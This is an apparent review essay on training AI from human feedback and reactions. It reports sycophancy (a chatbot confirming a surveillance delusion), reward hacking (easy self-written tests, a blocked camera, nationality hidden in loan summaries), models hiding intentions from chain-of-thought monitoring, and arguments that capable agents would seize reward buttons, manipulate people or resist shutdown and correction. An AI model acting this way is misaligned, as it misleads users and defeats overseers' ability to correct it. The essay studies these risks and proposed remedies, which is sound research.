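Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, which experiments can't show. For *Who's in Charge?*, they examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They had Claude models classify and summarize the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a validation test, the main classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings, on a four-level scale, more than 95% of the time.

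The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or take over decisions that depend on personal values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user valued or did next. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, which they found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

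Usually, the chatbot agreed too readily with something the user already believed. In some conversations, people described coincidences as proof that someone was watching them, the chatbot replied "CONFIRMED", and their stories became more elaborate. In others, users asked it to write their romantic messages, choose the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

Some users showed signs of having acted on a false belief (0.048% of conversations) or against their own values (0.018%). For example, people sent messages the chatbot had drafted and later said the words weren't really theirs. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

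Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average. Some of these users may have regretted the advice later, which a thumbs-up given at the time can't show. But the researchers acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to someone else. Personal conversations may also attract more thumbs-ups for unrelated reasons, so this result doesn't establish that loss of control caused the approval.

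A reward model can have the same problem. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential.

Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. Chatbots may have made their users more deferential, different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more for other reasons.

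### Telling welcome influence from unwelcome

Friends and teachers change what people want too. A good writing teacher may turn a student who hates criticism into one who asks for it, and the student will probably be grateful. Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of influence may be the main reason to use an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. They also show that the mathematics can't separate the good cases from the bad. If a coach turns a man who hates running into one who loves it, the numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's.

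Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether a person ends up with accurate beliefs, value judgements that are really their own, and actions that fit their values. On this view, changing people's behaviour or making them rely on something isn't wrong in itself. Sailors who use GPS lose the skill of navigating by the stars, but still go where they want. Patients can defer to a doctor without losing control of their lives if the doctor acts in what they consider their interests. The coach passes the first part of this test if he tells the truth about running, whereas a chatbot that confirms an imaginary surveillance plot fails it.

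Deciding whether a value is someone's own is harder, since everyone gets some of their values from other people. Regret is a useful sign that something has gone wrong, but a person who has been thoroughly manipulated won't feel any. Bob, for example, would thank the system for what it had shown him once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

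$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

for every state of mind $\theta$ that the person could reach. The left side is the policy's expected value according to that state of mind, and the right side is the expected value of the system doing nothing.

Suppose a day without the chatbot is worth 3 points to the novelist in either state of mind. Constant praise fails the test because it is worth only 2 when she wants candour. Blunt candour also fails, because it is worth only 1 when she wants praise. A reply that points out what works in the chapter before criticizing the rest might be worth 5 in one state and 4 in the other, and would pass, but training on daily ratings would still favour praise.

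The test can also be too strict. In Bob's case, the only option that passes is leaving him alone. Any possible self can veto an action, even a self that only manipulation could produce. For example, the man who hates running could veto a coach he would later thank.

Another approach is to ask whether a person would still accept the influence if they knew how it worked. The paper on socioaffective alignment similarly calls for tools to help people recognize patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The student probably wouldn't mind learning that her teacher had planned to get her used to criticism, but the novelist might mind a great deal learning that the chatbot praised everybody's chapters. This approach doesn't settle every case, because the would-be poet could understand exactly what a system was doing and still be torn between his ambition and his happiness.

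Researchers could try this test on sycophantic advice. After the chat, they could tell participants that the adviser had been set up to approve of whatever they had done, and show them what the disapproving version would have said. They could then ask participants again whether they wanted to apologize and how they rated the advice. If the ratings fell sharply, the original ratings would have depended on participants not knowing how the adviser had been set up or what the other version would have said.

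## What a far more capable agent would do with the signal

A chatbot can influence people only by talking to them. A much more capable agent might also control money, run laboratories or operate on brains, which would give it many more ways to get good reactions. Nobody can test such an agent yet, so researchers have argued about it mainly through thought experiments.

### Hibbard's loving machines

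*Super-intelligent Machines*, a column by Hibbard (2001), proposed a form of socially grounded feedback for machines much smarter than people. Hibbard distrusted fixed laws of robot behaviour because a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for every human.

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recogniser into a more intelligent machine as a permanent source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions would count towards its reward, so it would have a reason to consider more than people's immediate reactions.

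Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed, though he gave no formula for this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued on a mailing list in May 2003 that a drug that made everyone euphoric would meet the goal of Hibbard's machine, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. In his view, the machine would seem to work well until it had the power to make them.

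Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, friends, food and freedom, and would promote those instead of seeking immediate rewards. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts from touch, warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He also wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

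This is a fair description of Hibbard, but it doesn't show that a machine would be the same. A machine rewarded for happy voices could get them by being a friend to people, but it could also get them by playing a tape recorder. Hibbard rejects the tape recorder because he cares about his wife. He would need to explain how a machine that gets its reward from the sound would come to care about her too.

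### Whether the machine would learn the wrong concept

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a person and would not be fooled by such pictures. His *Reply to AIRisk* accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

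Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that a machine could understand exactly what its programmers wanted and still do what its code rewards. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. It doesn't read the code, notice that the programmers meant something else, and hand it back for correction. While the machine is too weak to make tiny smiley faces, it never receives feedback that they don't count. Once it can make them, its programmers' frowns are too few to matter.

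In a second email, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, gave a more general argument, which starts by counting. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible images is

$$N = 2^{65{,}536}$$

A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into smiles and non-smiles, so there are $2^N$ possible concepts. Now suppose people label $n$ different images. Each label settles the answer for one image and leaves the others open, so the number of concepts that fit all the labels is

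$$2^{N-n}$$

Any unlabelled image is a smile under exactly half of these concepts. A machine therefore can't determine from the labels alone whether a molecular smiley face is a smile. Its answer depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to select some concepts over others, and that bias may not match what people want. Yudkowsky suggests that people find the right answer obvious because they are using their own values to decide what should count.

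In his emails, Hibbard also pointed to a revised proposal from 2004, in which the recogniser would never stop learning. One part of the machine would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when those people agreed with it. Another part would learn how to act, and would be rewarded when people were happy. The advantage is that as soon as the first tiny smiley faces appeared, people could tell the machine that they don't count. But Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine could make things that its recogniser counted as people and have those things agree with it.

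Hibbard's later defenders say he proposed teaching a machine to recognise happiness from several kinds of evidence and making happiness its goal before it became powerful, and that he never proposed rewarding pictures of smiles. They add that neural networks have become far better at learning vague human concepts from examples than most people expected in 2008. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a neural network could learn to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. A few years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go with the help of neural networks trained on past games. One of its networks, playing without searching through future moves, beat a strong open-source program 85% of the time.

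The defenders are right that a modern recogniser would be very unlikely to confuse a molecular smiley face with a happy person. But a reward also has to stay accurate when an agent searches for the highest score, and the empathy model in *Echo-N1* did not.

Critics also answer that an agent can know what people value without caring about it. An agent that learns about the world will learn a lot about human values, whatever its goal, because the knowledge helps it predict people. Hibbard's plan needs that understanding to be in the reward from the start. This looks more feasible now than it did in 2001, because developers can use one language model to judge another, as Tencent's researchers did with simulated feelings. It is still uncertain whether such a judge would remain reliable against an agent much more capable than itself.

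### When the concept is right

Even if engineers built a perfect recogniser, which counted every real human smile and nothing else, Yudkowsky thinks the result would be a disaster. Once the machine was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them. This would happen even though the recogniser was working perfectly, because controlling people is the easiest way to get smiles.

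Such a machine would seem safe early on, when it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A reader commenting under the post adds that a machine that understood its situation would please people mainly to stop them from correcting it, unless it heavily discounted the future. At 1,000 smiles a day, it would collect about 3.65 million in ten years. If it could later produce a trillion, the early smiles would be less than four millionths of the total.

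Hibbard eventually accepted much of this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admits that the kind of machine he had proposed would change people to make them easier to satisfy. By then he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction" as the goal, but this had the same flaw, because the machine could still alter the person whose satisfaction it was meant to raise. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but called it moot.

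Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, tries to repair the flaw. In the version he rejects, the value of a possible future to person $d$ is

$$u_d^{\text{future}}(\text{future})$$

which means that people judge the future by the values they will have when it arrives. He replaces it with

$$u_d^{\text{now}}(\text{future})$$

so that they judge it by the values they have today. The system would simulate each person as they are now, let the simulated person explore the possible future, and ask for a rating from 0 to 1. It would then average the ratings. Here is an invented example for a woman with back pain:

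| What the system does | Rating by her future values | Rating by her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Cures her back pain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alters her brain so that she is always content | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The repaired version favours curing her back, rather than altering her brain as the rejected version did. Anyone the system predicts will be dead counts as 0, which removes the incentive to raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

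The repair requires an extremely accurate model of every person. It also relies on how a simulated person reacts to a simulated future, so the system could still choose a future that looks better than it is. It also risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Hibbard recognises that people would not want a machine to run the world by the prejudices of past centuries, so he wants the system to relearn people's values regularly. But if the system has influenced those values in the meantime, the new standard will partly reflect its own influence.

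### Byrnes's objection to Silver

Silver's hope that signs of distress would stop a paperclip maximizer has the same problem as Hibbard's plan. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that an agent that loses reward when people show distress can gain by suppressing the signs or by altering the people. For example, the system could not record the distress of a man locked in a room with no microphone.

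Byrnes finds similar loopholes in signals unrelated to emotion. An agent with the goal of improving someone's fitness could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the person unless they exercise. An agent whose reward comes from a Spanish exam in five years could spend those years gathering money in case it proved useful, or threaten the examiner.

Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme lets the user's feedback choose among many such rewards. Byrnes imagines a scheme with 100 adjustable weights and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If the policy that earns the most reward is dangerous under every setting of the weights, then any setting the user's feedback selects will lead to a dangerous policy.

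The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the premise that every combination of weights is dangerous. Byrnes doesn't prove this premise. He supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't find a way to exploit. The examples also assume an agent that can overpower people and pursues its reward to the limit. A fitness app can't imprison its users, and a user's complaint about a sore knee would probably improve its advice.

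Byrnes agrees that correction works well now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once agents are good enough at planning to treat being switched off as one more obstacle. Until then, each round of correction would produce better products and make the method look safer than it is. If he is right, a long record of agents responding well to people's distress would be weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would respond.

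A more hopeful commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very capable, because agents that learn to fool their judges write code and papers that only look good. Byrnes replied that people could wait before giving the reward. For example, an owner could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars honestly, and press a reward button only after the money had arrived and a long check had found nothing wrong. The delay deals with flattery, because the owner judges results rather than promises, but it doesn't stop the agent from seizing the button once it can.

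Byrnes compares this arrangement to controlling someone by giving them an addictive drug and keeping the recipe secret. He thinks the arrangement would be good enough to make money but not to produce reliable research on AI safety, because people can't easily tell whether such research is right, even after a long time.

Sutton's public remarks address a different question, whether people should worry about such agents at all. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he says that these AIs don't exist yet and suggests that the fear may come from us rather than from them. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton predict a great deal about future agents in their own paper from how the agents' algorithms work, and he thinks people can predict dangers the same way. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant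 advanced agents autonomy. Someone who holds that view may not regard an agent with its own goals as a failure, but the view doesn't address the worry that the agent would control people to get its reward.

### Whether an agent trained on smiles would want smiles

Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Silver all imagine a machine that tries to get the thing it receives reward for. Some researchers think this skips an important step, because reward doesn't put a goal into an agent. They argue that it strengthens whatever was going on inside the agent just before the reward arrived. Suppose someone watches an agent through a hidden webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. A common prediction is that the agent, once powerful enough, will paralyse the person's face into a smile. But in the sceptics' view, if the agent told a joke when someone was nearby and the person smiled,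 training makes it more likely to tell jokes when people are nearby. The agent may end up with many such habits without wanting smiles or knowing that the button exists.

A simple model shows why the agent's early behaviour matters so much. Suppose that an agent chooses between telling a joke, worth $r_J$, and taking control of the person's face, worth $r_C$. It takes control with probability $p$. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average training step changes the log-odds of taking control in proportion to

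$$p(1-p)(r_C - r_J)$$

If $r_C$ is 100 and $r_J$ is 1, the push towards taking control is about 25 when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.0001 when $p$ is one in a million. Real training reinforces only what the agent does, so it never teaches the agent to take control if the agent never tries to. The formula for the best policy in RLHF, by contrast, weights every possible answer, including those the agent never tries.

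This reassurance has limits. In the model, a single successful attempt could make another much more likely. An agent that can plan may not need to discover the idea by chance, and language models' training data already includes descriptions of reward buttons and how to seize them. The sceptics answer that knowing about a reward is different from wanting it. People know that their brains have reward systems, yet most don't arrange their lives around stimulating them directly.

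Other researchers argue that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that one simple goal combined with a general ability to plan may be more compact than thousands of separate habits. The goal need not be smiles or reward, but it would have to fit the reward closely throughout training. Training seems most likely to produce such a planner when the agent learns many different tasks, because a general ability to plan is most useful there. But nobody has shown that a planner with a simple goal is the more compact solution, and the result may depend as much on the path training takes as on which solution is most compact.

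Byrnes accepts that what an agent wants can differ from what it gets reward for, as it does in people. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may avoid it because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Some people with alcoholism even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In both cases, people act on their learned values instead of pursuing the reward. This is good for them, but Byrnes sees it as a warning to programmers that an agent might protect its learned goals from its programmers' corrections in the same way.

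So an agent that doesn't want smiles isn't necessarily safe, and the sceptics don't claim that it is. Many of them expect something to go wrong but don't know what. Their argument weakens the prediction that an agent would control people's faces, but it also weakens the case for socially grounded feedback. An agent would stop making paperclips as soon as people became distressed only if it cared about their distress. If it had only learned a habit of telling jokes, it would have no reason to stop, at least until further training changed it.

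### Why social feedback works on people

Children learn from smiles, frowns and praise, and most of them grow into adults who care about others. Hibbard's comparison with a baby relies on this. Byrnes thinks this learning works only because people are born with the right reward function.

Byrnes illustrates the point with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone who sees him learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. Similarly, an agent can learn all about kindness, and even what others are thinking, without wanting to be kind. He says that psychologists who tried to teach empathy to sociopaths taught them to fake it better. Most people are different because they want to fit in for its own sake, especially with people they admire.

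Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes much of this to a drive he calls Approval Reward. It works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If you are talking to your friend Zoe, you feel good when she seems pleased and bad when she seems upset, so you come to want her to like what you do. According to Byrnes, the drive then spreads to situations where she isn't there and you only imagine what she would think.

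This sounds like Hibbard's machine, which also gets reward when people look happy. The difference lies in what the reward responds to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it depends on events outside the agent, such as what an observer sees. Approval Reward depends on the agent's thoughts as well:

$$r_{\text{button}} = f(\text{what the observer sees})$$

$$r_{\text{approval}} = f(\text{what happens},\ \text{what the agent is thinking})$$

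Suppose a baker drops a loaf on the floor when nobody is around, and putting it back on the shelf saves trouble worth 2 points. An observer who notices will press a button that takes 10 points from the baker, but the observer notices only one time in ten. The average penalty is 1 point, so the baker gains by selling the loaf, and gains more by first checking whether the observer is looking. A baker with Approval Reward might lose 3 points just by imagining the customers' disgust. That loss comes while the baker is still considering the idea, and hiding the loaf's history from the customers doesn't remove it.

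This is why Byrnes thinks an observer with a button can't reproduce the effect. If you secretly press a reward button whenever your robot follows a rule, he expects the robot to learn to want you to notice it following rules, but not to take pride in following them when nobody is watching. Developers could try to get closer to the effect by penalizing bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning, but in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, strong pressure of this kind taught models to hide their intentions.

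Byrnes attributes several human habits to Approval Reward. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car feels proud from the first week, so they are rewarded long before they get the car. People also judge their own desires by whether their friends would admire those desires, so they can want a cake and wish they didn't. And if someone dislikes the way you are helping them, you will usually try to help in another way. This last habit matters most for safety, because Silver wants his agent to do the same when its paperclips upset people.

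The drive also has less attractive effects. Byrnes says it makes people seek credit and status and avoid blame. The behavior it encourages also depends on whose approval a person wants, so someone who admires a cruel group may feel proud of being cruel.

### What language models may have inherited

Byrnes thinks today's language models show some effects of Approval Reward even though nobody built it into them. Before any training on feedback, a model learns to predict text that people have written. If the next letter is "a", the model learns to produce "a" in that context, so it learns to imitate people directly from observing their behaviour. By contrast, a person who sees a friend take up skateboarding may or may not copy them, depending partly on whether they admire the friend.

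On this view, a model acts kindly because it imitates kind people, and Byrnes takes the apparent kindness of current models as some evidence that they aren't just pretending. He expects the effect to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results even when a decent person wouldn't have got them that way. He doesn't claim to know whether the imitated kindness would survive in much more capable language models, and he doubts that such models will lead to human-level AI.

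The manipulation experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that the kindness a model inherits from earlier training gives limited protection, since a few rounds of training on user feedback removed it.

An agent that learned mainly from its own experience would have no such inheritance. Byrnes expects it to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. Nearly all published reward functions respond only to outward behaviour. Even a faithful copy of the human drive might work differently in a machine that didn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people.

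### How much of this is established

Neuroscience supports the general idea that brains learn from reward. Hibbard cites studies in which activity in animals' brains closely matched learning algorithms designed by computer scientists. Those matches don't show that people have a special reward for approval, or that imagined approval triggers it.

Byrnes hypothesizes that a circuit built around small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, produces both compassion and spite, and that Approval Reward is one of the circuit's effects. He says that the cell groups themselves are hypothetical and that the details of how Approval Reward works are not yet settled. He goes beyond this hypothesis when he claims that Approval Reward probably acts thousands of times a day, and that it produces most of the desires people are proud of.

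People feel shame about things that nobody will ever discover, which fits the hypothesis but also fits other explanations. For example, a child whose parents often find out about secret misbehaviour might learn to feel uneasy about all misbehaviour through ordinary rewards and punishments, without any special drive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could test whether the proposed cells respond when a person only imagines a friend's approval, and whether people with damage to those cells stop caring about approval while still learning normally from other rewards.

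Something like Approval Reward would reduce what a chatbot gains from flattery. An ordinary chatbot gets its reward when the novelist who wants honest criticism likes its reply. A chatbot with this drive would also respond to how she would feel about its plan. It would lose reward as soon as it considered winning her over with false praise, because she would hate to find out.

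## Ways to learn from reactions without rewarding their manufacture

Nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward into a chatbot, but developers have other ways to reduce the reward for false praise. Some methods keep people's reactions as the reward and correct for what the reactions miss. Meta added a separate safety score, Williams and colleagues had another model veto harmful conversations, and Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. Other methods change how a reaction is used, when people give it, or how far ahead the system can gain reward from it.

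### Smiles as evidence

A system can learn from a smile without being rewarded for it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot has to work them out from what the person does. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

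In such a game, a smile matters only because it changes the robot's estimate of how well it has served the person. Say the estimate starts at 50%, and people smile in 80% of the cases where the system has served them well and 20% of the cases where it hasn't. After a smile, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

But if the system has just told a joke, a smile is weaker evidence, because badly served people often smile at jokes too.

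| | Smiles when well served | Smiles when badly served | Estimate after a smile | Estimate after no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joke | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Joke | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

If the system correctly accounts for how often people smile after a joke, it can't raise its average estimate of success by joking. After a joke, 80% of people smile and the estimate rises to 56%, while 20% don't and it falls to 25%, so the average is still 50%. Joking also makes the reaction less informative. If the system takes a smile to mean success and no smile to mean failure, it is wrong 20% of the time without a joke and 40% of the time with one. A system that needs to find out whether to change course therefore does better to wait until it has found out before joking.

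This depends on having the right percentages. If the system used the no-joke figures after telling a joke, its average estimate would rise to 68%, even though nobody was better served. If developers then rewarded high estimates, they would be rewarding jokes again.

To get the percentages right, developers need cases where they know independently whether people were well served, both with and without jokes. Cui and colleagues could collect such data for their taxi because the observers had money at stake. A chatbot has far more ways to make someone smile, and it may come to use some that nobody has measured. Developers can also read too much into repeated smiles. Two independent smiles would raise the estimate from 50% to 94%, but if the person smiles a lot anyway, the second adds almost no information.

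Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to many other kinds of behaviour. They treat what a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, could have left it running. The probability of switching it off is

$$\frac{e^{\beta r_{\text{stop}}}}{e^{\beta r_{\text{stop}}} + e^{\beta r_{\text{continue}}}}$$

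where each $r$ is what that option is worth to the person, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty.) Let $\beta$ be 1 and stopping be worth 0, and suppose the robot starts out treating it as equally likely that continuing is worth 2 or −2. People would switch it off 88% of the time in the bad case and 12% of the time in the good one. If someone does so, the probability of the bad case rises from 50% to 88%.

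If the person was watching and does nothing, that is equally strong evidence for the good case. Someone who has left the room hasn't chosen anything, so the robot can't learn anything from their silence. This approach treats silence more carefully than Amazon's Alexa system does.

Praise also needs interpreting. Jeon and colleagues cite research showing that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A system that took praise at face value could therefore earn more of it by first lowering expectations. Jeon and colleagues also warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, adapting to feedback may leave it with a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

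People may also change their behaviour once they know a robot is learning from it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48, she would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that took this at face value would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total of about 48 points. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She does better by giving the robot a clearer signal of her preferences than by doing what she would do alone. The museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions for the Super Mario agent were doing something similar. In an assistance game, unlike in Kingsford's scheme, it can help if people know that they are judging an agent, as long as the robot takes that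 knowledge into account.

Solving these games takes a lot of computation. In the original method, a plan has to specify what the person would do under every possible set of preferences, so three actions and ten possible sets give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that avoids this exponential growth and makes it possible to drop the assumption that the person acts rationally. In the larger problems this method could solve, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot did better by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

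The harder problems with assistance games concern their assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person and the robot both know at the start how likely each possible goal is, which is unrealistic for a stranger opening a chatbot. The original game also treats preferences as fixed, so it can't represent a novelist who gradually comes to want praise. Most of the support for assistance games comes from proofs and small simulated tasks. Cui and colleagues' taxi task is closer to socially grounded feedback because it used real facial reactions, but it had only three kinds of object to rank.

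### Judging after the consequences

Getting better at interpreting smiles doesn't help much when someone is smiling because they haven't discovered a mistake yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this by delaying the judgment. A simulated customer talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer then judges the conversation in light of that outcome. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot can't get a better simulated outcome by sounding optimistic.

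In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customers had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,438 scored 0.77.

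The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons and used a larger Llama model to simulate the customers and the outcomes. The table shows results for one of their training methods.

| When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

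In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate judgements recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't include that television's resolution. The version trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant used one version, decided whether to buy something, and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Finally, all participants rated the chatbot again.

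| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. This is good evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of service, and that delayed judgement can help. But a language model made all the judgements used in training. People took part only in the test, where they asked about a requirement the researchers had given them and received prewritten answers.

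The researchers checked those judgements by asking people to choose between chatbots from two shops. In all 10 scenarios, the language model picked the same shop as most of the 30 participants. That is encouraging, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%.

The method also worked with a weaker simulator. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, the true value of customers' decisions fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Simulating the outcome is easy here, though, because the product's description shows whether it meets the requirement. Simulating what a year of praise does to a novelist's work would be much harder. If the simulator consistently underestimated that harm, training would favour praise, even though the chatbot could not influence the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages will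 need simulations that adapt to them.

Detecting slow harms also requires long simulations. If the reward is the same every day and the daily discount factor is $\gamma$, the share of the total value that comes after the first $n$ days is $\gamma^n$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a judge who sees only the first month misses 74% of the value, while one who sees a whole year misses less than 3%.

Some harms stay hidden no matter how long the judge waits. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products, so a chatbot could have talked them out of a good purchase without their finding out. Hindsight may also fail when the chatbot has changed what the person wants, as in Bob's case.

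### A short horizon with a far-sighted judge

Judging by outcomes has another danger, because a capable agent can learn to arrange outcomes that look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't let later outcomes affect the reward for an earlier action. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

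$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how far the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but the training algorithm gives the agent no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps.

This would protect the novelist while she still wants candour. On the first day she values candour more than praise, and the higher scores that praise leads to later don't count under MONA. The overseer's judgement also counters the tendency of short-sighted systems to favour clickbait. If a misleading headline scores 5 points today and an honest one scores 3, the overseer can take 4 points off the misleading one for the trust it will lose.

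The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests.

In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When trained with MONA,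 the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect points for both boxes, but MONA agents didn't.

MONA is aimed at schemes in which an early step makes a later one rewarding, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix flattery that is rewarded immediately. Once the novelist values praise at 9 and candour at 1, a chatbot trained with MONA will praise her unless the overseer objects strongly enough. The agent also still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer. Hindsight is the more promising remedy for a shop's chatbot that lies about televisions, because each lie is rewarded immediately.

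The two methods also conflict. In a further loan experiment, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result in place of the overseer's judgement. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality, this time in a way that influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens next, and they consider this safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems.

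Under MONA, a reaction that arrives several steps later can't affect the reward for the action that caused it. This is a serious drawback for socially grounded feedback, because much of the safety argument relies on people's reactions revealing harm that nobody foresaw. Developers could still use later complaints to improve the overseer between training runs, but the more automatic that process became, the more it would resemble training on outcomes.

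MONA also makes agents less capable. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough to detect and correct. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes thinks the method is too limiting for the agents he worries about. He points out that Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that people don't understand, which is what MONA is designed to prevent.

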